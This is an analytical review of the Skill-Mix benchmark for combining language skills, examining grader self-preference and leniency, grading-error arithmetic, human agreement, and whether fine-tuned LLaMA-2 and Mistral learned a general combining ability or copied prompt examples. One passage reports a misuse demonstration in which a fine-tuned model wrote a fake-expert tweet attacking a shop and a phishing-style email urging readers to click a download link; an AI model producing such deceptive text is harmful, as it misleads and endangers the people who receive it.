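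Family bias explains only part of the gap between the graders. With two skills, grading by LLaMA-2 raised the scores of both of these models from .05 to .53. With four, it raised the score of Qwen, an unrelated model, by 29 percentage points, almost as much as the 31 points for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. LLaMA-2's general leniency therefore accounts for much of the gap.

Yu and colleagues mention a similar but smaller bias in the GPT family, but they give no numbers, and their conference version omits the remark. The table can neither confirm nor rule out this bias. With two skills, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5-turbo well above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, while LLaMA-2 scored itself higher. Either grader could be favouring its own model family, and the 2023 test had no third grader for comparison.

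Yu and colleagues thought that the strongest model could probably grade even its own answers, as long as it had no memory of writing them, because grading is generally easier than doing well on a test. Later research gives some reason to doubt this. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark their own and each other's output against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria, such as a ban on commas, were objective enough for a program to check. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each model marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it.

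Some models were over 50% more likely to make this mistake on their own output than on that of unrelated models. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, but the mistake was rare, as 97% of its verdicts there were correct. On medical answers, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, while Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with other models'. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

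An extra 4 points would matter in a close ranking, but GPT-4's lead on Skill-Mix was much larger than that.

### Mistakes in marking

A program adds up the marks, so a wrong total from the model does not affect the grade. In one example based on a real LLaMA-2 response, the marks for a text about gardening add up to 4, but the model gave a total of 3.

Misunderstanding a skill is harder to correct. On the skill list, "complex question" means a loaded question with a hidden assumption. LLaMA-2 gave the point to a text in which someone asks how a person reconciles their career with their childhood dreams, apparently because the question is complex in the everyday sense. Yu and colleagues added definitions to the grading prompt to prevent such mistakes. But their example is less clear-cut than they suggest. The question does assume that the career and the dreams conflict, so a careful human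 grader might also have given the point.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion requiring all information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that stated the right period but contained older evidence, which the model missed. In another case, a model ignored the criterion about language and rewarded an answer for being in English, like the user's request. *RubricEval* (2026) found that most tested models were weak at judging whether a text stays on topic, which is one of the points in Skill-Mix. GPT-4o correctly judged only 67% of criteria about form.

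### Five people, five texts

Yu and colleagues compared the machine graders with people once, in a very small test. Five PhD students and postdocs who work on language technology graded five GPT-4 texts, each with four skills and seven points to mark, for a total of 35 points. For each point, Yu and colleagues calculated the average of the five human marks and their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the marks were. They also measured how far each machine's mark was from the human average.

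| Measure, averaged over 35 points | Result |
|---|---|
| Spread among the five people | .261 |
| Distance from the human average, GPT-4 | .257 |
| Distance from the human average, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .268 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and machines make errors of similar size, and that both models are reasonable graders. But the results mostly show how much the people disagreed. The standard deviation of five marks between 0 and 1 is at most about .5, when three people give a point and two refuse it. The average standard deviation was .261, so the people disagreed on at least roughly half of the 35 points.

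Both models also did worse than a good grader could have. If everyone gave only whole points, a grader that always agreed with the majority would have been about .12 to .21 from the human average. The models must therefore have disagreed with the majority on some points.

The test is far too small to show which machine is better. The difference between .257 and .268 comes to less than half a point across all five texts. The choice of texts is a bigger problem, because the two machines disagree most about texts from weaker models and the test included none of those. On GPT-4's four-skill texts, they give similar full-mark rates anyway, .52 and .57. The test therefore cannot show whether .28 or .90 is closer to the truth for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 more accurate, but they do not say how many they checked or how often each grader was wrong.

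Human graders were also less willing to give the point for making sense, which machine graders usually gave to more than 90% of texts. Yu and colleagues suspect that shortening the first answer often made the final text harder to follow. One line based on a real GPT-4 answer reads, "Gardening, the mind's soil yields a bouquet of confusion." Full marks require this point, so fewer texts would probably have earned full marks from human graders.

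Disagreement between people also makes it hard to measure a machine's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### How small errors add up

Full marks leave no room for grading errors. A text with five skills has to earn eight points. If a grader wrongly refuses each deserved point 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that a perfect text gets all eight is

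$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

so a third of perfect texts fail. With two skills, a text needs only five points, and 23% of perfect texts would fail. Grading errors alone would therefore make scores fall as k rises, even for a model that never made a mistake.

Skill-Mix has two safeguards against this. The first is to keep the best of three attempts. If a model writes three perfect texts, the grader will wrongly fail all three only about 4% of the time. The second is a majority vote over three rounds of grading, which removes many random errors. If the grader is wrong 5% of the time in each round, the vote reduces the error rate to about 0.7%. But if the grader misapplies a skill's definition, it may make the same mistake in every round, and voting will not help.

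Wrongly awarded points also add up. Suppose a student model leaves out one skill in all three attempts, and the grader wrongly gives the missing point 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model still earns full marks on 14% of combinations. The best-of-three rule, which protects good texts from a strict grader, makes this problem worse.

An error rate of 5% is realistic, or even low. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two people and a language model marked answers against yes-or-no criteria. The people agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 marks, while the model agreed with one of them on 89.5% and with the other on 87%. Most of the model's errors were lenient. If agreement rates were the same on Skill-Mix and agreement on each point were independent of the others, two people would give identical marks on all eight points 64% of the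 time, and the model and a person would do so only 33% to 41% of the time.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which also requires an output to pass every check, reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. Neither Skill-Mix paper reports these rates, so readers cannot correct the published scores for grading errors.

### Which of the 2023 results depend on the grader?

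GPT-4 leads under both graders. When LLaMA-2 did the grading, GPT-4 tied with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on combinations of two skills but was clearly ahead on combinations of three and five. With five skills, it scored .63, and the runner-up, Xwin-LM, scored .27. Larger LLaMA-2 models also scored higher than smaller ones under both graders, although the largest was grading itself when LLaMA-2 was the grader.

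The number of skills at which a model fails depends on the grader, and is usually higher when LLaMA-2 grades than when GPT-4 does. The claim that small models can hardly combine three skills therefore assumes that GPT-4's stricter grading is right. GPT-4's grades are probably closer to the truth, given the spot checks, but the evidence is weak.

The second grader, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, adds little evidence for the claims about cramming, because those claims compare other models with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, so it was grading its own answers as well as theirs. Yu and colleagues also say that both graders ranked Tigerbot below LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, but their published LLaMA-2 grades do not include Tigerbot.

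The estimate that GPT-4 goes beyond its training data is the most exposed to grading errors, because it relies on the hardest version of the test, which only GPT-4 graded. With five skills, GPT-4's failures were usually only about one skill short. A grader that wrongly gave the missing point 5% of the time could produce most or all of GPT-4's score of .12, depending on how often the other attempts were equally close. The grader may also have wrongly failed some real successes. Without a second grader or a large human check, nobody can tell how the two kinds of error balance out.

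### GPT-4 as writer, filter and examiner

In the fine-tuning study, GPT-4 wrote and filtered the practice texts and then graded the student models. If GPT-4 mistook a weak phrase for a metaphor, texts with that phrase could stay in the training data. The students could then learn to produce the phrase, and GPT-4 could wrongly give them credit for it. They could also pick up GPT-4's style, which GPT-4 might favour for reasons unrelated to the skills.

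In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested directly for this kind of circularity. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models in pairs.

Li and colleagues measured by what percentage a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average from the two judges. The excess between the students of GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% for Mistral and 27.9% for Qwen. If a student won half of its comparisons on average, an excess of 23.6% would mean it won about 62% under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge. There was almost no bias between the students of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3.

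In further tests, the judges' bias was greatest with the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features such as format, which would be a concern for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models in the Skill-Mix study. But Li and colleagues' judges chose between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges do that than when they mark separate criteria, as in Skill-Mix. The bias in Skill-Mix is therefore probably lower than these figures.

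### Claude grades the same model

Zhao and colleagues responded to the concern by having Claude 3 Opus regrade LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on the test with all skills. The table gives the full-mark rates:

| Student model and grader | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, GPT-4 | .24 | .02 | .01 | .00 |
| Original model, Claude | .31 | .07 | .08 | .00 |
| One-skill texts, GPT-4 | .27 | .05 | .00 | .00 |
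| One-skill texts, Claude | .45 | .14 | .02 | .00 |
| Up to three skills, GPT-4 | .65 | .33 | .15 | .06 |
| Up to three skills, Claude | .69 | .57 | .26 | .10 |
| Up to three skills, both graders | .58 | .29 | .12 | .05 |

Claude's grades are good evidence that the improvement is not just GPT-4 giving higher grades to its own style. With three skills, the fine-tuned model's success rate was .57 under Claude and .33 under GPT-4, and its gain over the original model was also larger under Claude. Claude generally grades more leniently, so the odds of success give a fairer comparison. With two skills, where the original model succeeded often enough for this comparison to be meaningful, the odds rose about sixfold under GPT-4 and fivefold under Claude, so favouritism could explain little of the gain.

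The graders agreed less about individual combinations. With three skills, both gave full marks on 29% and neither did on 39%. On nearly all of the remaining 32%, only Claude gave full marks. A strict reader could use .29 as the score, counting only the combinations that both graders passed. The original model scored .01 by that standard, so the improvement is still large.

Even so, two graders can make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 essay marks that one specialised judging program got wrong. All five language models in the comparison gave the same wrong mark on 10 of them. Agreement between GPT-4 and Claude is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between graders whose errors are unrelated.

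Zhao and colleagues also checked some texts by hand and printed examples, but they give no count. One example, written by the fine-tuned model, was supposed to include a categorical syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises. The model wrote that no plumber is a mechanic and all plumbers fix pipes, so no mechanic is a plumber. The conclusion restates the first premise and doesn't depend on the second. Whether this deserves a point depends on how strict the grader is.

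In Claude's marks for the original model, the skill fraction jumps from .48 with three skills to .64 with four, then falls to .42 with five. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this odd jump. The full-mark rate also rises between three and four skills, from .07 to .08, but that could easily be chance. GPT-4's marks show no similar jump, with skill fractions of .42 for three skills and .40 for four. A mistake in the grading or the table may explain the difference. If the four-skill baseline is too high, Claude's results understate the improvement at that level.

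The choice of grader matters more for the control model, which was trained only on single skills. With GPT-4 as grader, its two-skill rate barely changed after training, from .24 to .27. With Claude as grader, the rate rose from .31 to .45, more than a third of the gain from the full training set. The claim that training on skills separately does little to help LLaMA-2 combine them is therefore less well supported than the claim that the full training works.

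Claude also did not regrade Mistral's texts or the separate test on held-out skills. Only about a tenth of the possible triples in the all-skills test consist entirely of held-out skills, so the regrading provides little evidence about them. There is no particular reason to expect GPT-4 to favour those texts, but the paper's most important result still depends on GPT-4's grades alone.

Switching to a newer grader would not automatically solve the problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in reasoning models too, and reduced it by rewriting the answers in a common style. This would be risky for Skill-Mix, because rewriting could remove a metaphor or complete an argument that the student had left unfinished.

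### One model, two starting scores

LLaMA-2-13B-Chat got different scores in the two papers, even though GPT-4 was the grader in both and both applied the rule against naming skills. Its two-skill rate was .13 in the 2023 paper and .24 in the 2024 paper. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness and the wording of the request.

The wording does not explain this gap well, because it should have differed between the two papers only for combinations of more than two skills. Chance is a more plausible explanation. If both scores come from 100 combinations, an 11-point gap is near the edge of what chance would produce. OpenAI also updated GPT-4 during this period, so the grader may have changed.

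This uncertainty matters little for the main fine-tuning result, because LLaMA-2's two-skill rate rose to .65, a large gain from either starting point. It matters more when a comparison uses scores from both papers. The fine-tuned Mistral clearly outscored GPT-3.5-turbo with two and three skills, but its two-skill score is too close to GPT-4's to show which model was better.

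## What did the fine-tuned models learn?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to a "meta-skill", a general ability to combine skills, because the models improved on held-out skills and on sets of four and five skills. A model that had only memorised particular combinations should not have improved on either.

That rules out memorised combinations as the full explanation, but other kinds of learning would also carry over to new sets. The models may have become better at each skill separately, learned the routine of the test, or learned to reuse the examples that come with every request.

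### Better command of single skills

To test the first possibility, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on only the 4,077 one-skill texts. Each cell below gives the full-mark rates for the original model, the copy trained on one-skill texts, and the copy trained on all the texts.

| Student model and setting | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, training skills | .52 → .87 → .89 | .17 → .15 → .51 | .02 → .00 → .24 | .00 → .00 → .08 |
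| LLaMA-2, held-out skills | .46 → .87 → .96 | .28 → .43 → .78 | .04 → .05 → .37 | .01 → .01 → .09 |
| Mistral, training skills | .86 → .95 → .92 | .18 → .43 → .66 | .05 → .10 → .34 | .01 → .03 → .18 |
| Mistral, held-out skills | .85 → .97 → .97 | .48 → .64 → .86 | .08 → .20 → .49 | .01 → .05 → .26 |

The one-skill texts account for 15 of the 50 points that LLaMA-2 gained on held-out pairs and 12 of the 41 points that Mistral gained on held-out triples. Mistral's one-skill training looks more important when measured in odds, since it nearly tripled the odds of success on triples before the multi-skill texts nearly quadrupled them.

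The best evidence against this explanation is that the multi-skill texts sometimes improved performance on combinations while barely changing it on single skills. Mistral's one-skill rate on held-out skills was .97 with either set of texts, but its rate on triples was .49 with the multi-skill texts and .20 with the others. LLaMA-2's rate on single training skills rose only from .87 to .89, while its rate on pairs of them rose from .15 to .51. Best-of-three scores this close to 1 can hide differences between single attempts, but Mistral's one-skill rates average .95 across the three test settings under both kinds of training, so a large hidden difference is unlikely.

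LLaMA-2's results on held-out skills are harder to interpret. Its rate on single held-out skills rose from .87 to .96 when Zhao and colleagues added the multi-skill texts, even though none of those texts contains a held-out skill. If skills and attempts were independent, that rise alone would lift the rate on pairs from about .57 to .82, a gain of 25 points. The actual gain was 35. Better command of single skills could therefore explain more of this result than the control suggests, though it wouldn't explain why the one-skill model scored only .43 on pairs, below the predicted .57.

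The control was also trained for the number of steps chosen for the full set of texts, so the one-skill model may have gone through its texts as many as 63 times, compared with about 18 for the full set. Repeating single-skill answers so often could have taught it to show one skill and stop, which would make the control look weaker than it should. One-skill practice also accounts for a much larger share of LLaMA-2's gain on pairs under Claude's grading than under GPT-4's.

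### From one skill to both

The published averages also reveal what the models got wrong on pairs. A combination has a skill fraction of 1 if the best attempt earns full marks and one half if it shows only one of the two skills. If graders gave only whole points, the share of combinations with exactly one skill is therefore twice the gap between the skill fraction and the full-mark rate. For held-out pairs, this gives:

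| Student model and fine-tuning texts | Both skills | Only one | Neither, or another fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, original | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| LLaMA-2, one-skill texts | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| LLaMA-2, all texts | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral, original | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| Mistral, one-skill texts | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Mistral, all texts | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on one-skill texts removed nearly all of LLaMA-2's complete failures, but more than half of its best answers still showed only one skill. Fine-tuning on multi-skill texts turned most of those into answers with both skills. This is what one would expect if the multi-skill texts taught the model something about handling several skills at once.

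### Better command of the format

A model has to put its text after the right label, stay on topic, respect the sentence limit, avoid naming the skills and revise its answer when asked. The one-skill texts teach all of this, because each is a complete exchange with both messages. Their answers have the same one-sentence limit as answers with two skills. The control therefore covers most of what a model could gain on pairs from learning the format.

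Another check is the measure that allows one fault in topic, sense or length. If the original models had lost many points to such faults, their scores on this measure would be much higher. On held-out pairs, it raises LLaMA-2 only from .28 to .32 and Mistral from .48 to .56. On triples, it raises them by 1 and 3 points.

A response that names a skill loses the point for that skill, so naming is penalized even under the forgiving measure. When Yu and colleagues introduced the rule against naming, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's rate fell by 9 points on pairs and 4 on triples. Learning to follow that rule could therefore explain a modest part of the model's later 41-point gain on pairs from the full list, and very little of its 31-point gain on triples.

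In one part of the routine, found only in the multi-skill texts, the request lists several skills and the answer must cover all of them. A model could learn to write a clause for each listed skill and join the clauses. This habit would work with any skills, so it fits Zhao and colleagues' definition of a meta-skill. But it is much less impressive than finding one situation in which all the skills belong. Either approach can earn full marks if the grader accepts that the result makes sense, so full marks don't show which one a model learned.

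### Copying from the request

Every request includes an example of each skill, and the grading instructions do not forbid reusing these examples. Zhao and colleagues give two comparisons of LLaMA-2's answers before and after fine-tuning to show that the model had learned to combine skills rather than to fool the grader. In both comparisons, the fine-tuned model's answer borrows from the request.

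One request is for a text about plumbers that uses four skills: tu quoque (dismissing an argument because the speaker is a hypocrite), a categorical syllogism, an aphorism and self-motivation. The table compares the examples in the request with the fine-tuned model's answer.

| Skill | Example in the request | Fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tu quoque | A smoker tells someone not to smoke | A cigar smoker tells someone to stop smoking |
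| Categorical syllogism | Geese, birds and felines | Plumbers, mechanics and pipes |
| Aphorism | "Pride goeth before a fall" | The same proverb, word for word |
| Self-motivation | Finishing a task to earn time on video games | Finishing a task to earn a video game reward |

For three of the four skills, the model reuses material from the request. Only the syllogism, which is flawed, is about plumbers. The model joins the pieces with "and remember" and a dash, but nothing else connects the cigar, the proverb and the video games.

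In the other comparison, about Japan, the fine-tuned model borrows from the request without even showing the skill, availability bias. The request's example is people who think cars are safer than planes because plane crashes get so much publicity. The model wrote that, "like a plane crash", a tea ceremony may seem dull to an outsider, which leaves out the point about publicity.

These examples show that fine-tuned models' answers sometimes rely heavily on the request. Two texts are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Zhao and colleagues may not have chosen them at random. They also don't report the texts' grades, so the plumbers text may not have earned full marks.

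The habit of borrowing from the request's examples predates the fine-tuning. The original LLaMA-2 also answered the plumbers request with a cigar smoker who tells someone to stop smoking. In Yu and colleagues' examples of failed answers, two models wrote about a duellist called Gareth, the name in the request's example of a statistical syllogism. GPT-4, in a text about the Ottoman Empire, asked whether all men who wield knives are criminals, an idea from the example of the fallacy of accident. None of these texts earned full marks, so borrowing does not guarantee success.

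Copying is still a serious alternative explanation. It would carry over perfectly to held-out skills, which also come with examples, so it could explain why those skills improved as much as the training skills. But the original models and the one-skill models could copy too, so copying explains the gain only if training on the multi-skill texts made the models copy more often or more successfully. They could have learned to do so from GPT-4's texts, if GPT-4 borrowed in those texts as it did in 2023. However, a model that relied entirely on copying should not do much worse with four skills than with three, yet LLaMA-2 fell from .37 with three to .09 with four.

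Nobody has published a count of borrowed phrases, so copying could explain a little or a lot of the gain. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the evaluation with definitions but no examples and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

### How separate were the held-out skills?

Zhao and colleagues say in their main text that the held-out skills were never present in fine-tuning, and mention only in a footnote that these skills appear in the one-skill texts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models could combine skills that were absent from fine-tuning.

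A bigger problem is that some held-out skills closely resemble skills the models had practised in combination, such as presuppositions and loaded questions. Some also share the form of an argument. The training list's example of the fallacy of division is that Americans eat a lot of hamburgers, Bob is American, and therefore Bob eats a lot of hamburgers. The held-out statistical syllogism also moves from a generalisation to a person it covers, and then to a conclusion about that person. A model that has learned to fit the first into a sentence with a metaphor has therefore had useful practice for the second.

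The printed training list labels five biases as reasoning, including hindsight bias and availability bias. Moving them to the held-out list would leave 54 training skills and 50 held-out skills, close to the 53 and 48 that the paper reports, so they were probably held out and printed in the wrong table. But anchoring, another cognitive bias, appears in the training list under rhetoric, so the two groups overlap whichever list the five belong in.

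Other held-out skills, such as expressing gratitude, seeking help and the common-sense rule that objects stay where people leave them, are not obviously similar to any training skill. If the gains were just as large on these, overlap between the training and held-out skills would matter little. Zhao and colleagues publish no results for individual skills, so readers cannot check this.

Zhao and colleagues give two examples that each include a skill from outside the list. To demonstrate possible misuse, they asked the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to combine an appeal to authority and jargon with either a "false claim of expertise" or "email writing". For the first request, the model wrote a tweet in which it posed as "a seasoned agrologist" and attacked a shop's organic produce. For the second, it wrote an email in which it posed as a sushi master and urged readers to click a link to download an app.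 They report that the original model could not fulfil either request, but don't say whether it tried or refused. The tweet also ends with hashtags such as #AppealToAuthority, which would lose points in the test. The two texts suggest that the ability may extend to unpractised skills, but they are too few to establish it.

### Success falls faster than independence predicts

If the models had fully learned to combine skills, adding another skill should not make the others harder to show. Success would still fall as k grows, but at a predictable rate. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 succeeded on .78 of held-out pairs. If that came from two independent skills with equal chances, each chance would be the square root of .78, or about .88. The predictions for three and four skills are then

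$$0.78^{3/2} \approx 0.69, \qquad 0.78^{4/2} \approx 0.61$$

The observed rates were .37 and .09.

Part of this gap comes from the best-of-three rule. If attempts are independent, .78 corresponds to a success rate of only about .40 on each attempt, and about .63 for each skill. Each extra skill then lowers the predicted score more. The table gives both predictions for held-out skills, ignoring failures to stay on topic, make sense or keep to the length limit.

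| Student model | Basis | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Predicted from the reported rate | .69 | .61 | .54 |
| LLaMA-2 | Predicted from single attempts | .58 | .40 | .27 |
| LLaMA-2 | Observed | .37 | .09 | .02 |
| Mistral | Predicted from the reported rate | .80 | .74 | .69 |
| Mistral | Predicted from single attempts | .70 | .55 | .41 |
| Mistral | Observed | .49 | .26 | .13 |

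Both models fall well short of both predictions. The sentence limit is not an obvious cause, because it allows more sentences per skill as k grows, from one sentence for two skills to three sentences for four.

It would be natural to conclude that skills get in each other's way, but a test of ordinary instructions suggests a simpler possibility. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints on one text, such as a banned letter or an exact number of paragraphs. Programs did all the checking, so no grader's judgement affected the results. The average pass rate for each constraint followed this formula closely:

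$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each extra constraint lowered the average pass rate per constraint to about 92% of its previous level. Failures were nearly independent, with little sign that particular pairs of constraints clashed. The chance of meeting every constraint can therefore fall faster than a fixed pass rate predicts, simply because a longer list makes the model less reliable on the average constraint.

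Skill-Mix shows a similar decline. As the number of held-out skills rose from two to five, the skill fraction fell from .88 to .60 for the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and from .93 to .74 for Mistral. The comparison is loose, since counting paragraphs is very different from inventing a situation that suits both a syllogism and a metaphor, where the requirements seem more likely to conflict.

Vasileva also found that adding constraints most hurt models' performance on constraints they had to track throughout a text, and hardly affected simple one-off choices. If the same is true of Skill-Mix, adding skills should affect a fully stated modus ponens more than a cliché. Planning before writing did not help Vasileva's models, and only greater reliability on each constraint made a lasting difference. Zhao and colleagues' texts may likewise have made models more reliable on each skill when a request lists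 several. Such an ability would be general and carry over to new skills, but it clearly weakens as the list grows.

### The 11% bar

Even if the models learned a general ability, they may have used it on combinations that were already in their pre-training data. In Zhao and colleagues' check with five uncommon skills, both models scored 6% on the full list of skills, below the 11% threshold.

Zhao and colleagues set their threshold by taking Yu and colleagues' estimate of .068 matching texts per combination in RedPajama and scaling it up to the size of LLaMA-2's corpus. If the estimate is right, a model that scores above the threshold must have produced at least one new combination. Yu and colleagues had also multiplied by 3/2, to require that over a third of GPT-4's correct answers be new. Zhao and colleagues leave out this factor, which would raise their threshold to about 17%.

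At 6%, the models fail both versions, so the calculation cannot rule out that they had seen the combinations before. Both models scored zero on the same test before fine-tuning, so if pre-training did contain these combinations, the models could not use them until they were fine-tuned.

On training skills, LLaMA-2's 16% is above only the lower bar, while Mistral's 23% is above both. But the estimate uses the average frequency of all the uncommon skills, and the training skills may be more common than that. The calculation raises the frequency to the fifth power, so a small difference in frequency changes the result a lot. If the training skills were 10% more frequent than the average, the lower bar would rise to 18%, above LLaMA-2's score. If they were 16% more frequent, it would reach Mistral's score too.

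### Evidence from inside the models

Test scores alone may never be enough to tell whether a fine-tuned model learned a general ability to combine skills or a habit of covering every item on a list. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. No published study appears to have done this for Skill-Mix, but two papers on other tasks suggest how it might be done.

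*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) examined task vectors, patterns of activation that encode which task a model is carrying out. Using the open model Llama-3 8B, it compared the vectors from prompts that demonstrated one task with those from prompts that mixed several. One set of tasks was translation into French, German and Italian. An answer needs to complete only one of these tasks, whereas a Skill-Mix text must show every skill together.

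The method in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) is closer to what Skill-Mix requires. It runs a model with and without an instruction and computes the difference between the activations. Adding that difference to the model's activations makes it follow the instruction even when the prompt omits it. The method can control format and length at the same time, so a model can respond to at least two of these differences in one text. Differences computed from an instruction-tuned model also work in its base model, which had only pre-training, and sometimes work better than the base model's own.

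For Skill-Mix, researchers could first find the model's internal signal for each skill, then check for both signals when a request names two skills. If the original LLaMA-2 carries both signals but uses only one skill in its text, it fails during writing. If one signal is missing, the model has lost part of the request before it starts writing.

To provide evidence for a meta-skill, researchers would still have to find an internal change that came from practice on the training skills and transfer it to the original model. The change would have to improve the model's ability to combine held-out skills without altering its single-skill scores, and removing it from the fine-tuned model would have to undo the gain. The effect would also have to occur when the requests contain no examples to copy.

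## Do other training methods and other tasks give the same answer?

Skill-Mix mainly tests simultaneous composition, where a text can lack the required metaphor and still contain a valid syllogism. In sequential composition, an early mistake can make every later step wrong. The two kinds overlap a little, since a modus ponens is a short chain of three statements.

Most later studies use sequential tasks, such as arithmetic or operations on lists. These usually have one correct answer that a program can check, which removes the doubts about graders. The studies mostly agree with Zhao and colleagues that practice on small combinations helps with combinations a model has not seen. They disagree about whether a model can combine skills it has only practised separately.

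### Joining skills learned separately

*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* describes a way to prepare a model for combinations without showing it any. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In ordinary training on single skills, this reasoning always comes straight after the question, so the model never practises using one skill after writing about another. The researchers therefore inserted random letters between the question and the reasoning in some examples, and marked off the letters as if they were an earlier stage of the work. In the test, one marker prompts the model to start reasoning, and a second prompts it to continue with the next skill.

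For Skill-Mix, the researchers treated literary and rhetorical skills as two separate tasks and tested the models on pairs with one skill from each. They combined the two tasks in two ways. In joint training, one model learned from both sets of examples. In merging, they trained a separate copy on each set and then added together the changes that training had made to the parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded the texts, with these full-mark rates:

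| Training | Llama 2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt (better of two versions) | 7.3% | 34.7% |
| Merging, ordinary examples | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Merging, examples with random letters | 19.6% | 39.6% |
| Joint training, ordinary examples | 17.6% | 42.0% |
| Joint training, examples with random letters | 22.9% | 49.0% |

These percentages all match whole numbers of successes out of 245, so the test probably had 245 questions. With that many questions, chance could produce a gap of up to about 9 points, so it could explain the 7-point gap between 42.0% and 49.0%. But the random letters helped in all four comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck.

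In one sequential task, the model has to find the next letter of the alphabet and do a multiplication with its character code. Qwen got 3.6% of these problems right after joint training on ordinary examples, and 96.3% with random letters in the training examples. The model trained on ordinary examples did badly because its reasoning always followed the pattern for multiplication and never the pattern for finding the next letter. Similarly, after one-skill training, more than half of LLaMA-2's best Skill-Mix answers to held-out pairs showed only one skill.

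That is also the method's most favourable comparison. Merged ordinary models already solved 70.4% of the same problems. On another string task, which combined joining letters with finding the next one, random letters lowered the merged model's score from 54.8% to 19.2%. The method also had a small effect on Qwen's Skill-Mix reasoning, raising the share of answers that mentioned both kinds of skill from 37.6% to 42.0%.

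The researchers left logical skills out of the pairs but added them for a test with three skills. In that test, joint training with random letters raised Qwen's full-mark rate from 28.2% to 33.1%. The method requires the evaluator to know how many skills a question needs and to insert a marker for each, so the model does not have to decide when to move on to the next skill.

Practice on real combinations still helped. The researchers gave the models up to 500 questions about pairs, along with finished answers, had them write reasoning that led to those answers, and trained them on that reasoning. Qwen's rate rose from 49.0% to 57.6% if it had already learned from examples with random letters, and from 42.0% to 44.9% if it had learned from ordinary ones.

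### New words for new skills

*Skill Neologisms* extends the model's vocabulary and leaves its parameters unchanged. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. For each new skill, the researchers added 20 invented tokens and adjusted only their numbers until the model performed the skill whenever the tokens appeared in a request. In principle, a user can then combine two skills by putting both sets of tokens in one request.

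They tried this on modus ponens and statistical syllogism. For each skill, GPT-5 wrote 300 training texts that showed it alone or with one or two other skills, but never with the other target skill. The invented tokens then replaced the skill's name in the request. On 50 questions that required both skills, a model with only one set of tokens did well on that skill but not on the other. With both sets, it usually showed both skills, although it had never been trained on the pair.

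This is the mildest kind of new combination, because each skill had already appeared with other partners. The test also covers only one pair, with GPT-5 as both writer and grader, and chance could move a score based on 50 questions by up to 14 points. Still, the result bears on the worry that the skills on the Skill-Mix list are too closely related. Both target skills are forms of argument that move from premises to a conclusion, yet training on one did not bring the other up to the same level. The same was true of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

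A second experiment, with operations on strings of digits, measured how much the earlier partners matter. The researchers first trained a small model to combine up to three familiar operations, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each. They then taught it two new operations, one at a time, through invented tokens. The first shifts the digits to the right, and the second replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. In each run, they left one familiar operation out of the new training texts and tested the new operation with it. The total number of training texts was always 100,000.

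| Operations per training text | Shift with the left-out operation | Odd/even with the left-out operation |
|---|---|---|
| One | .46 | .36 |
| Up to two | .72 | .60 |
| Up to three | .72 | .85 |

The first row resembles the mixed combinations in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The model had practised the new operation only on its own, but it had practised combining other operations. It succeeded on well over a third of the new pairs, more than random guessing could achieve, so its practice at combining operations carried over in part. It did much better still when it had also practised the new operation with other partners. The results varied a lot depending on which operation was left out, especially for the odd/even operation in the first row.

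With more than 20 invented tokens, the model still did well on familiar partners but got worse on the left-out one. The researchers infer that having few adjustable values forces training to find a general version of the skill, because there is no room to store each pairing separately. If so, fine-tuning a whole model, as Zhao and colleagues did, leaves much more room to memorise pairings, though their models still improved on held-out skills.

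### Single steps or whole tasks?

In supervised fine-tuning, the method used by Zhao and colleagues, a model learns to predict answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version, called GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the scores of the model's other attempts at the same problem.

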